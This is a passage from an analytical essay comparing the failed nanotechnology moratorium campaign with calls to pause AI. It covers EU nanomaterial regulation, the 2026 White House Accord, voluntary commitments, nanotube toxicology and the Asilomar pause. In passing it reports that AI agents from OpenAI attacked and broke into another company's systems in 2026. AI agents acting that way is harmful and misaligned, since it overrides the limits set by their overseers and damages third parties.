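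Outsiders also have votes, which matter more than 1,171 signatures if enough people care. Elected officials can impose the penalties that Karpf finds missing from voluntary schemes. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions on AI were growing as control of the federal government was about to change.

### Who had heard of it?

The nanotechnology campaigners could get little help from voters, because most voters did not know what nanotechnology was. In early 2004, a survey for the British academies' study found that 29% of people in Britain had heard the word and 19% could offer some definition. Of those who could define it, 68% expected nanotechnology to improve life and only 4% thought it would make things worse. Awareness did not grow much during the campaign. In the United States, the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates found that 42% of adults had heard nothing about nanotechnology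 in 2006, and 49% in 2008.

*From Bio to Nano*, a study of the British controversy over GM crops by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, found that the big campaigning organisations were largely responding to unease that new, independent networks had already begun to express. ETC's success against GM crops might suggest instead that a skilled group can create public alarm from nothing. Some scientists and executives who had worked on the crops believed this, and blamed campaigners and the press for spreading lies. But Greenpeace was unsure what to do next after making headlines in 1996 with a protest against Monsanto's first shipload of GM soya, and Friends of the Earth took up the subject only in 1998.

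Their account relies on ten interviews and the researchers' own experience of the campaigns, so it isn't conclusive, but it fits what happened next. People were already uneasy about GM crops when ETC campaigned on them, whereas ETC had to explain nanotechnology before it could warn anyone about it.

Kearnes and colleagues also found that the argument about GM crops had never been only about safety. People objected to corporate control of food and to having no choice about what they ate, but the official system could consider only the risks of each crop, so they had to present their other objections as concerns about safety. Unlike nanoparticles in sunscreen, AI does raise worries of that kind, as the 2023 signatories' concerns about jobs and corporate power showed.

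In October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. That is a far larger potential constituency than ETC ever had. But some of the 64% might be satisfied with Amodei's speed limit and not support a pause, and the poll doesn't show how many would change their vote over the issue.

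## What did the calls change without a moratorium?

Governments can reject a campaign's main demand and still adopt something milder. No country halted nanotechnology, but since 2013 companies that sell cosmetics in the European Union have had to name nanomaterials on the label and report many of them before sale. Similarly, no country paused AI in 2023, but that year governments held a summit on AI safety and began founding institutes to test models. It is hard to show that the calls for a halt caused these measures.

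### What the British academies recommended

The British government commissioned its study of nanotechnology in June 2003, five months after the ETC Group presented *The Big Down*. By then the group's warnings had reached some influential people. In April, newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, by some accounts because he had read ETC's report. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers 2012) describes a gathering at the European Parliament that year where Caroline Lucas, a British Green, warned that "innovation is running ahead of regulation" and participants called for a moratorium. However, according to Jim Thomas of ETC, the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, was saying in 2003 that existing regulations covered nanotechnology adequately.

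The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering disagreed with him in their report of 29 July 2004. *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* (Kalaugher, 2004) quotes Ann Dowling, who chaired the study, as saying there was "a gap in the current regulation of nanoparticles". A company could start making a familiar chemical in much smaller particles without having to test it again. ETC had made the same complaint about American sunscreen two years earlier.

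The academies rejected a moratorium, but they recommended that:

- regulators treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, even if they had already assessed the same substance in a larger form;
- an independent scientific committee approve nanoparticles before companies put them in consumer products such as cosmetics;
- companies list these ingredients on the label and publish their safety tests;
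- nobody use free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until researchers had studied the effects, and everyone avoid releasing them "as far as possible";
- a standing group watch for problems with new technologies of all kinds and publish its work.

Pat Mooney welcomed the standing group as a national version of the international body he had wanted all along.

### "De facto moratorium?"

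ETC Group listed the recommendations in a news release the same day. After the one about safety assessments before sale, it added "De facto moratorium?" in brackets. It also asked what should happen to products already in the shops and accused the academies of rejecting a moratorium more for political than scientific reasons.

A rule that no new ingredient can go on sale until a committee approves it makes every new ingredient wait, which is close to what ETC demanded in July 2002. But the wait ends separately for each ingredient, so nobody has to decide when the whole field is safe. This avoids the moratorium's problem with exit conditions. The rule would also have applied only to ingredients in consumer products, so factories could have kept making nanotubes for industry.

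A system of approvals can still become a moratorium in practice if officials stop approving anything. European governments did roughly this with genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, without passing a ban.

The advice on cleaning up pollution called for an actual halt, though a narrow one, and it had some effect. British specialists in contaminated land later described a voluntary moratorium on injecting iron nanoparticles into polluted ground, a technique American companies were already using.

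The government replied to the academies in February 2005. Ministers accepted much of the analysis, promised to review the regulations and set up a group to coordinate research. They declined to pay for the new research centre, so toxicologists had to compete for existing funds. Two years later the government's own Council for Science and Technology found that ministers had been spending about £600,000 a year on studying the risks of nanomaterials, roughly a tenth of what the academies had proposed. The environment department also invited companies to report voluntarily which nanomaterials they made, and received about a dozen submissions in two years.

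The immediate result in Britain was modest. The academies' main ideas became law later, mostly through the European Union, because the EU makes most of the rules on chemicals, cosmetics and food.

### What became law in Europe

In 2009 members of the European Parliament began adding clauses on nanomaterials to laws that were already under revision, which was easier than passing a new law on nanotechnology. They started with cosmetics, where the clause required labels for nanomaterials. Germany objected that shoppers might mistake the label for a warning. Jaspers repeats a rumour that the cosmetics industry accepted labels to avoid a broader requirement for approval before sale.

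| EU law | Applies from | Main duties for nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics regulation, 2009 | July 2013 | Put "(nano)" after the ingredient's name; notify the Commission six months before sale, unless the law already requires approval |
| Food labelling regulation, 2011 | December 2014 | Put "(nano)" after the ingredient's name |
| Novel foods regulation, 2015 | January 2018 | Obtain approval before selling food that consists of engineered nanomaterials |
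| Amended chemicals rules, 2018 | January 2020 | Give regulators separate data on the nanoscale forms of a registered chemical |

EU cosmetics law requires approval for colourings, preservatives and ultraviolet filters. In 2016 the Commission gave the nanoscale forms of titanium dioxide and zinc oxide their own entries on the list of permitted filters. Companies may not use them in products, such as some sprays, that could carry them into people's lungs. This settled ETC's original complaint about sunscreen, at least in Europe, 14 years after the group made it, and the products stayed on sale in the meantime.

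In 2024 the European Commission banned a dozen nanomaterials from cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum and copper, after its scientific advisers raised concerns about their safety.

The food rules show that what a restriction is called can affect whether it is adopted. In 2010 the Parliament's environment committee tried to ban food made with nanotechnology until each product had passed a specific risk assessment. The Commission and the member states rejected the ban. In 2015 the EU adopted the novel foods regulation, which prohibits the sale of food made of engineered nanomaterials until the Commission has approved it, normally after an assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. The regulation covers fewer products than the committee wanted, but its effect on those products is nearly the same.

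### How much of this did the campaigners cause?

The dates suggest ETC had some influence. The group asked for a moratorium in July 2002, when few politicians had heard of nanoparticles, and within two years ministers had commissioned a study and the European Commission had promised timely regulation. But others were raising the same concerns. The scientists at Rice University who warned American regulators in March 2002 were ETC's source, and the toxicologists at NASA and DuPont would have published their results on nanotubes without ETC. The German parliament's technology office and the insurance company Swiss Re also warned about nanomaterials in 2003 and 2004.

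Jaspers gives most of the credit to officials who wanted to avoid another fight like the one over GM crops. The Commission had raised its spending on nanotechnology from about €45 million a year to €1.3 billion for 2002 to 2006, so it had a lot to lose. Janez Potočnik, then the commissioner for research, said in 2006 that if Europe did not address problems early, "they will come back later with more force". Many companies agreed. In a Commission survey published in 2010, only 30% of respondents from industry firmly opposed new rules on nanomaterials.

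Jaspers thinks campaigners had little influence on the new clauses. They were busy with GM crops and a general overhaul of chemicals law, so they had few people to spare, and most of the pressure for the clauses came from Green politicians. Friends of the Earth admitted in 2010 that such groups had had "a limited impact" on the regulation of nanotechnology. This is good evidence, because campaigning groups usually have reasons to exaggerate their influence. However, it covers the later years better than the period from 2002 to 2004, when ETC was largely alone in campaigning on the subject.

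The dispute over GM crops is also not entirely separate from the campaigners, since ETC had taken part in it. Officials feared a repeat because they had seen what campaigners could do. When ETC asked for a moratorium on nanoparticles, an official in Brussels could see the danger in ignoring the request without being convinced by the argument. This kind of influence leaves little evidence, and Jaspers concedes that it is hard to prove that officials learned from the earlier dispute. He relies on their statements and the general course of the debate.

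ETC probably helped bring the question to officials earlier than scientists alone would have, but there is little sign that it determined what they decided. The duties in the 2009 cosmetics law are much closer to the academies' recommendations than to a moratorium, and the law's drafters had other reasons for acting.

### After the six-month letter

A good deal of AI policy followed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, and there is direct evidence that legislators noticed it. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published their own letter. They considered parts of the institute's letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention. They asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a world summit, but did not ask for a pause.

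Britain called the summit instead. Its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it in June, and it took place at Bletchley Park in November. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the same time. But Sunak was considering more than the letter. In May he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A week later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak responded to it publicly. The statement contained no specific demands, but it may have done more than the letter to bring about the summit, because its signatories included the heads of the leading companies.

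The letter came too late to be the original cause of the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Member states had already added such systems to their version of the AI Act in December 2022, and the Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for this before it called for a pause. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made the subject urgent. The letter could still have strengthened the final rules, which negotiators agreed in December 2023. The testing and reporting duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025.

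American officials turned to promises from companies, and in July 2023 seven made safety commitments to the White House. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explains that the commitments were not binding and applied only to future models more capable than any then available. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by committing not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", according to Britain's technology secretary, quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

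That conditional promise to stop is the closest these companies came to accepting the letter's demand. But each company could decide for itself whether the condition applied.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, more than three years after the letter, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed another set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made commitments in 2023, did not sign. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord's title does not refer to systems that outperform people at everything.

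NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent outside auditor to assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps. The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning the steps into law "over time". Trump also promised that day never to stifle AI's growth, so the accord should not be read as a limit on how fast the companies may develop AI.

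The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for independent experts to audit the safety protocols that laboratories would write during the pause. Its link to the accord is weak, however. The institute wanted all the laboratories to share the same protocols, whereas each signatory of the accord has its own controls. More recent events also explain the accord better, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents, Amodei's essay on pacing two weeks earlier and local opposition to data centres.

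A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord had set no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some at the start of December. Stan lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

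| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm commitment) | End of January 2027 |

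These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January who the auditors are. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before there is much to audit, because the minimum standards are due a month after the companies hire the auditors. And an auditor can find that a company has met its own standards even if those standards are poor.

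### How a radical demand can help a moderate one

A failed demand may still help groups that ask for less, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines named it in the 1980s, when he found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money as other groups became more militant. This may happen because people judge a proposal partly by comparison, so that a safety test looks mild beside a ban, or because officials fear that the radicals will win if the moderates get nothing.

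The history of nanotechnology fits both. The academies could reject a moratorium, appear reasonable to industry and still recommend approval before sale. Since 2023 the Future of Life Institute has made both kinds of demand itself. After calling for a pause and then a prohibition, it signed a more moderate letter to the Senate in September 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories wanted mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, and called these the minimum they would expect.

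The experimental evidence is less helpful to people who call for moratoriums. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with 2,772 participants, who read about invented animal rights or climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as damaging property. A radical agenda did not have this effect. ETC and the Future of Life Institute made radical demands in reports and letters, so the experiments give no reason to expect that these organizations made moderates more popular. Officials who bargain with campaigners may react differently from members of the public who read about them.

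A radical demand can also hurt moderates if opponents treat their demands as equally radical. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology did something similar in its reply to *The Big Down*, which blurred the difference between ETC's narrower and broader demands.

### How a promise can replace a law

Voluntary measures may instead reduce the pressure for binding ones. Suppose a law would reduce harm by 10 units, and legislators count the time and political trouble of passing it as equal to 6. Passing it gives a net gain of 4. If companies then promise to reduce harm by 5 themselves, the law would add only another 5. That is less than the 6 units of trouble, so legislators drop it, and the public gets half the protection it would have had.

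If a law is worth *B* and costs *C* to pass, companies can prevent it by offering slightly more than *B* − *C*, which is a little over 4 in the example. If a hostile president or a divided Congress raises the cost to 9, a promise worth little more than 1 is enough. So companies have to offer very little when a law is already unlikely to pass.

The accord looks like a small promise of this kind, but the dates show that it didn't cause the Senate's failure to act in September. In the middle of the month, senators were negotiating a serious bill, a draft of which would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, and Trump remained opposed to regulation. The Senate also blocked an AI "kill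 switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Republican (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled. It was published on the morning of 29 September, before Trump and the companies announced the accord.

The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). There was no vote, so nobody knows how many senators agreed with Cruz. Warner promised to try again, which is one sign that the accord had not satisfied everyone who wanted a law.

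The longer record is more worrying for supporters of regulation. When the first seven companies made their commitments in 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed hope that they would lead to binding measures. More than three years later, the main federal result was a second set of voluntary commitments. States did better, with California's SB 53 requiring large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul.

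Voluntary measures on nanotechnology were sometimes too weak or too narrow to satisfy legislators, who passed laws anyway. The European Commission published a voluntary code of conduct for researchers in 2008, but the European Parliament still passed labelling rules for cosmetics the next year. France required companies to report their nanomaterials after Britain's voluntary reporting scheme had attracted few participants.

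Congress will soon have a chance to do the same with the accord. Democrats take control in January, when the companies are supposed to finish their minimum standards. Senators could write the accord's steps into a bill and add penalties, or they could cite the new auditors as a reason to wait.

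## How much can one failed campaign prove?

The nanotechnology campaign failed in the sense that governments did not adopt a moratorium. Whether the critics were wrong to ask for one is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what toxicologists have learned since.

### Two decades of hindsight on nanomaterials

In 2002, Mark Wiesner wondered whether carbon nanotubes were the next asbestos, and nobody knew. Asbestos is dangerous largely because of its shape. Its long, thin fibres reach the mesothelium, the lining around the lungs and other organs, where they do not dissolve and immune cells cannot swallow them. Decades later, some people develop a cancer called mesothelioma.

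In *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity* (2008), Poland, Duffin and colleagues tested whether nanotubes could start the same process. They injected tubes into the abdomens of mice, using the abdominal lining as a stand-in for the chest lining. Long tubes caused inflammation and granulomas, but short tubes did not. According to the review *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, each mouse received only 50 micrograms, and the lesions appeared within a week. *Asbestos-like toxicity of some carbon nanotubes*, a post on the science blog Soft Machines, put the dangerous length at about 20 micrometres or more and called the study the best evidence so far for the comparison with asbestos.

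The experiment left two gaps, as National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* explained. Nobody knew whether inhaled tubes would reach the lining in large enough numbers, or whether the damage would turn into cancer. Later animal studies went a long way towards closing both:

- Mice that inhaled multi-walled nanotubes developed scarring in the lining of the lungs after about two weeks, and the tubes collected just beneath it. Carbon black, whose particles are not long and thin, caused no such scarring. Chemistry World's *Carbon nanotubes found to accumulate in the same region of the lungs* notes that the experiment lasted 14 weeks, too short a time to look for cancer.
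- When researchers put nanotubes into the windpipes of rats, 16% developed mesothelioma after about two years. In mice with long tubes injected into the chest, the figure was 10–25%, against 9% for asbestos. Both results appear in *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma*.
- Another team injected rats with tubes less than 1 micrometre long and found no mesothelioma two years later. The dose was at least eight times the one with which a different group had produced the cancer, so length again seems to matter more than quantity.

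In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of multi-walled nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans but found too little evidence to classify the others. Barbarino and Giordano (2021), in *Assessment of the Carcinogenicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Respiratory System*, still described the danger as a subject of intense research.

There is much less evidence from people. *A Human-Relevant 3D In Vitro Platform for an Effective and Rapid Simulation*, a 2020 paper on workplace exposure, reports no evidence that handling particular engineered nanomaterials had caused lung inflammation or its consequences in workers. According to *Club Cells*, a study in 14 Taiwanese factories compared 124 people who handled nanomaterials with 77 who did not, and found differences in markers of lung damage after six months. But the workers handled many different materials, and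 differences in markers do not show that anyone was ill. The human evidence on cancer is inconsistent for carbon black and titanium dioxide. One large group of German carbon black workers had double the usual cancer risk, but other groups did not show the same pattern, according to *Nanoparticles in Construction Materials and Other Applications, and Implications of Nanoparticle Use*.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Carbon Nanotubes That Look Like Asbestos, Behave Like Asbestos* (2008) pointed out that mesothelioma can take 30 to 40 years to appear. Someone who first breathed in nanotubes at work in 2005 might not fall ill until between 2035 and 2045. We would therefore expect to see no cases yet whether nanotubes were harmless or as bad as asbestos.

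The European Union did ban titanium dioxide as a food additive in 2022, nearly 18 years after the ETC Group asked for food with manufactured nanoparticles to be taken off the shelves. Food companies had used the pigment, known as E171, to whiten sweets and sauces. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2021 that it could not rule out damage to DNA and so could not set a safe daily amount, though it had not shown that the additive had harmed anyone. British and Canadian regulators reviewed the question and left the additive on sale. No more than half of its particles were smaller than 100 nanometres, which put it at or below the EU's threshold for a nanomaterial, so a moratorium that used the EU definition might not have covered it.

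The sunscreen ingredients that started the campaign have had the most favorable safety findings, except when used in sprays. European scientific advisers found no risk from nanoscale titanium dioxide applied to the skin.

The critics were right that companies were selling untested materials and that at least one family of them could be seriously dangerous, but they did not know which one. With hindsight, there was a good case for stopping work with long, stiff nanotubes outside sealed equipment, but nobody could have drafted that rule in 2002. The general halt ETC wanted would have held up a great many harmless products along with the dangerous nanotubes. Andrew Maynard, one of the scientists behind the 2008 mouse study, called the study's findings a "wakeup call" but thought society would lose too much by giving nanotubes up.

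### Why nobody built an assembler

Molecular manufacturing is the part of nanotechnology that critics wanted to keep out of even the laboratory. It has not been developed, although no government banned it. There are two main explanations for why it hasn't.

The first is that it is impossible, or far harder than Drexler thought. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) review the subject, which they call "atomically precise manufacturing". They accept that it does not exist and may never exist, but they do not think the doubts are decisive. They point to the living cells that Drexler cited, the microscopes that can move single atoms, and the simple molecular machines that won three chemists the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. These examples show that some molecular construction is possible, but not that anyone could build a general-purpose factory that works without water,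 which was the point Smalley disputed.

The second explanation is money. Drexler argued in 2004 that his vision had won nanotechnology its funding, and that scientists in other fields had then taken over the name and the budget. He thought the new leaders wanted to exclude molecular manufacturing partly because they feared that public alarm about its dangers would threaten their grants. Some evidence supports this. Umbrello and Baum also say that nanotechnology researchers played down the idea in favour of more modest goals. In its 2003 act, Congress ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", a less ambitious subject than Drexler's machines. The National Research Council, which carried out the study, reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would achieve. It recommended funding researchers who could support the theory with experiments.

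"Shut out" is a little too strong, because in 2008 the Pentagon's research agency helped pay for a project led by Zyvex on building with atomic precision. But the project cost about $10 million, while the whole federal nanotechnology programme was spending well over $1 billion a year.

The two explanations are hard to separate. Officials refused funding partly because they doubted the chemistry, and those doubts persisted partly because few people had the money to test them. More than 30 governments had nanotechnology programmes and none invested heavily in assemblers, which is evidence against blaming a few officials in Washington. But foreign funders often copied American priorities, which weakens that evidence.

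If Drexler was right about the motive, Bill Joy and the ETC Group succeeded in a way without persuading a single legislature, because their warnings frightened the field's leaders into dropping the research they wanted stopped. Nobody has shown that this happened. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes nanotechnology in its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* as a possible case of people resisting a valuable technology because of its dangers, but marks the case as one it has not investigated.

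In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns that when a state gives up on a technology, people later tend to assume it could never have worked, and so they undercount the times when somebody chose to hold back. Maas also finds that such restraint has been helped when a technology requires long development for an uncertain reward, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. Molecular manufacturing fits that description very well, since a partly developed assembler has no value to a customer, but AI does not, because companies have sold each generation of models and used the revenue to build the next.

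### Too many causes for one case

The campaign for a moratorium on nanomaterials had at least five weaknesses. Its scope was unclear and kept changing. Making the particles required no scarce input. Dozens of governments were competing. Nobody had seen the feared harm in people, and the campaigners had little standing among scientists. Any one of these weaknesses, or any combination, might have been enough to make the campaign fail, and a single failure is consistent with all 31 possibilities. It is also possible that none of them mattered and governments simply preferred safety rules to a halt.

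A single case says little even about the odds. Suppose someone has no idea how often calls for a halt succeed, and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the best estimate for the next one is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Before any cases are observed, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next campaign will succeed at one half. The nanotechnology failure lowers it to one third, and a single success elsewhere brings it back to one half. For someone who had already seen 18 such calls fail and none succeed, the nanotechnology failure would lower the estimate only from 1 in 20 to 1 in 21. The rule also assumes that every campaign has the same underlying chance of success, which favors the comparison between nanotechnology and AI.

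Other cases help more when they share some of the suspected causes but ended differently. The best known is the pause in recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different species. On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Berg and his colleagues also called for an international meeting early the next year.

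Everyone complied, though some scientists protested. The meeting took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and those present agreed to resume work under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own version in 1976, which matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. The strictest level included airlocks and showers on the way out. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants.

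This rules out some simple explanations of the nanotechnology failure. Berg's group admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", so a call for a moratorium can succeed before anyone has seen the danger. It can also succeed when the work requires nothing scarce. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of what the episode could teach people worried about AI, notes that new methods had suddenly put the experiments within reach of almost any laboratory.

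But too much else differed. The requested pause was narrow and short, the field was small, and few companies had a stake in it. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who developed the crucial technique, signed the letter themselves. Grace lists about a dozen factors that participants or observers thought important, including the speakers who frightened scientists with talk of lawsuits, and describes the episode as a single data point.

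During the 1970s American legislators proposed various legal controls on recombinant DNA, but no federal bill passed. Maryland and New York did regulate the research by state law, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a local ban for a time. Within the same country, the scientists' narrow request still did better than outsiders' broader demands, although the guidelines probably helped make those demands seem unnecessary. Berg thought the prospect of commercial products later ended interest in a ban.

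Researchers soon found that the dangers of recombinant DNA were minimal, so the pause, though adopted, was mostly unnecessary in hindsight. Governments rejected a nanotechnology moratorium that had at least one good reason behind it. Whether a call succeeds is therefore a poor guide to whether it was right. Grace adds that caution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist.

The pause also did not show that the precautions would have been enough. Grace imagines a dangerous organism that escapes once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. Such rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

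Solar geoengineering separates the causes in another way. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefits by mid-century at roughly a thousand times that. Yet two attempts since 2010 to test the method outdoors had both failed by March 2023, though AI Impacts describes no formal ban. Most climate scientists opposed such work, which made funding scarce, and small environmental groups fought each proposed experiment.

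| | Nanomaterials | Recombinant DNA | Geoengineering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wanted stopped | New commercial materials, later laboratory work too | Two types of experiment | Individual outdoor experiments |
| Who asked | Campaigners | Leading scientists in the field | Campaigners, with most climate scientists also opposed |
| Had anyone seen the feared harm? | Not in people | No | No |
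| Companies with products to sell | More than 100 | Very few | Almost none |
| Means of control | Product regulators, who did not use it | Research grants | Grants and local permission |
| Result | Rejected | Seven-month pause, then guidelines | Both tests cancelled |

Outsiders can evidently block research, so being an outsider does not by itself explain ETC's defeat. In both successful cases, many scientists favoured restraint and hardly anyone was selling anything, but ETC had neither advantage. These two conditions seem the most likely explanations for the different outcomes. Because they occurred together, these three cases cannot show which one matters more.

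Geoengineering also shows the risk of treating a case as settled. Researchers published only one or two papers a year on the subject before 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning chemist, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Since then, a small American company has released balloons of sulphur dioxide without waiting for approval, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

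Maas offers many more examples of restraint, including radiological "death dust" weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. These are good evidence against the claim that nobody ever holds back a useful technology, but weaker evidence about why restraint happens. For instance, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine and better for touring, but batteries that ran down quickly would explain much of that decline too.

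### What scholars have taken from nanotechnology

Few scholars have compared nanotechnology with AI at any length, and the best-known comparison is about public engagement, not moratoriums. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who made it in a 2023 commentary for *Nature Nanotechnology* and a shorter version for The Conversation, regard nanotechnology as a success. In their account, officials and researchers worked through the risks with activists, social scientists and others from outside the field, and so kept the public trust that the industry needed to grow. They thought the AI field was doing none of this, since the White House was mostly consulting chief executives and the Senate was mostly consulting technical experts.

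Maynard helped lead the American government's working group on the risks of nanotechnology, so he knows the history first-hand but is also assessing work he took part in. Like any lesson about the moratorium, the argument is weakened by relying on one case with several possible causes. Nanotechnology may have escaped a public backlash because of wide participation, or because nearly half of American adults had never heard of it, whereas few people now are unaware of AI.

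Maynard and Dudley also measure success by whether the technology thrives. Someone who wants AI development to stop would use a different measure, and might take their article as a warning that consultation can make a halt less likely.

Scholars have written much more about nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. A basic problem, discussed in several of them, is that history happened once and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. The surviving record may also be biased. Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because scholars use it for more than copying institutions. It gives them concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because serious people once considered similar ones. It also shows what will not work, and here the differences between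 two technologies can be as informative as the similarities.

Nanotechnology is useful in the same way, since its cheap furnaces make AI's dependence on a few chip factories stand out.

Hatz raises a further difficulty, that AI may change faster than researchers can finish their comparisons. Grace's 2015 study, for example, identified two large differences between recombinant DNA and AI. The biologists of 1974 faced an immediate risk, and leading scientists in the field raised the alarm themselves, which AI researchers rarely did. Both differences had largely disappeared by the summer of 2026, when AI agents had broken into another company's systems and 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had asked for the means to slow down.
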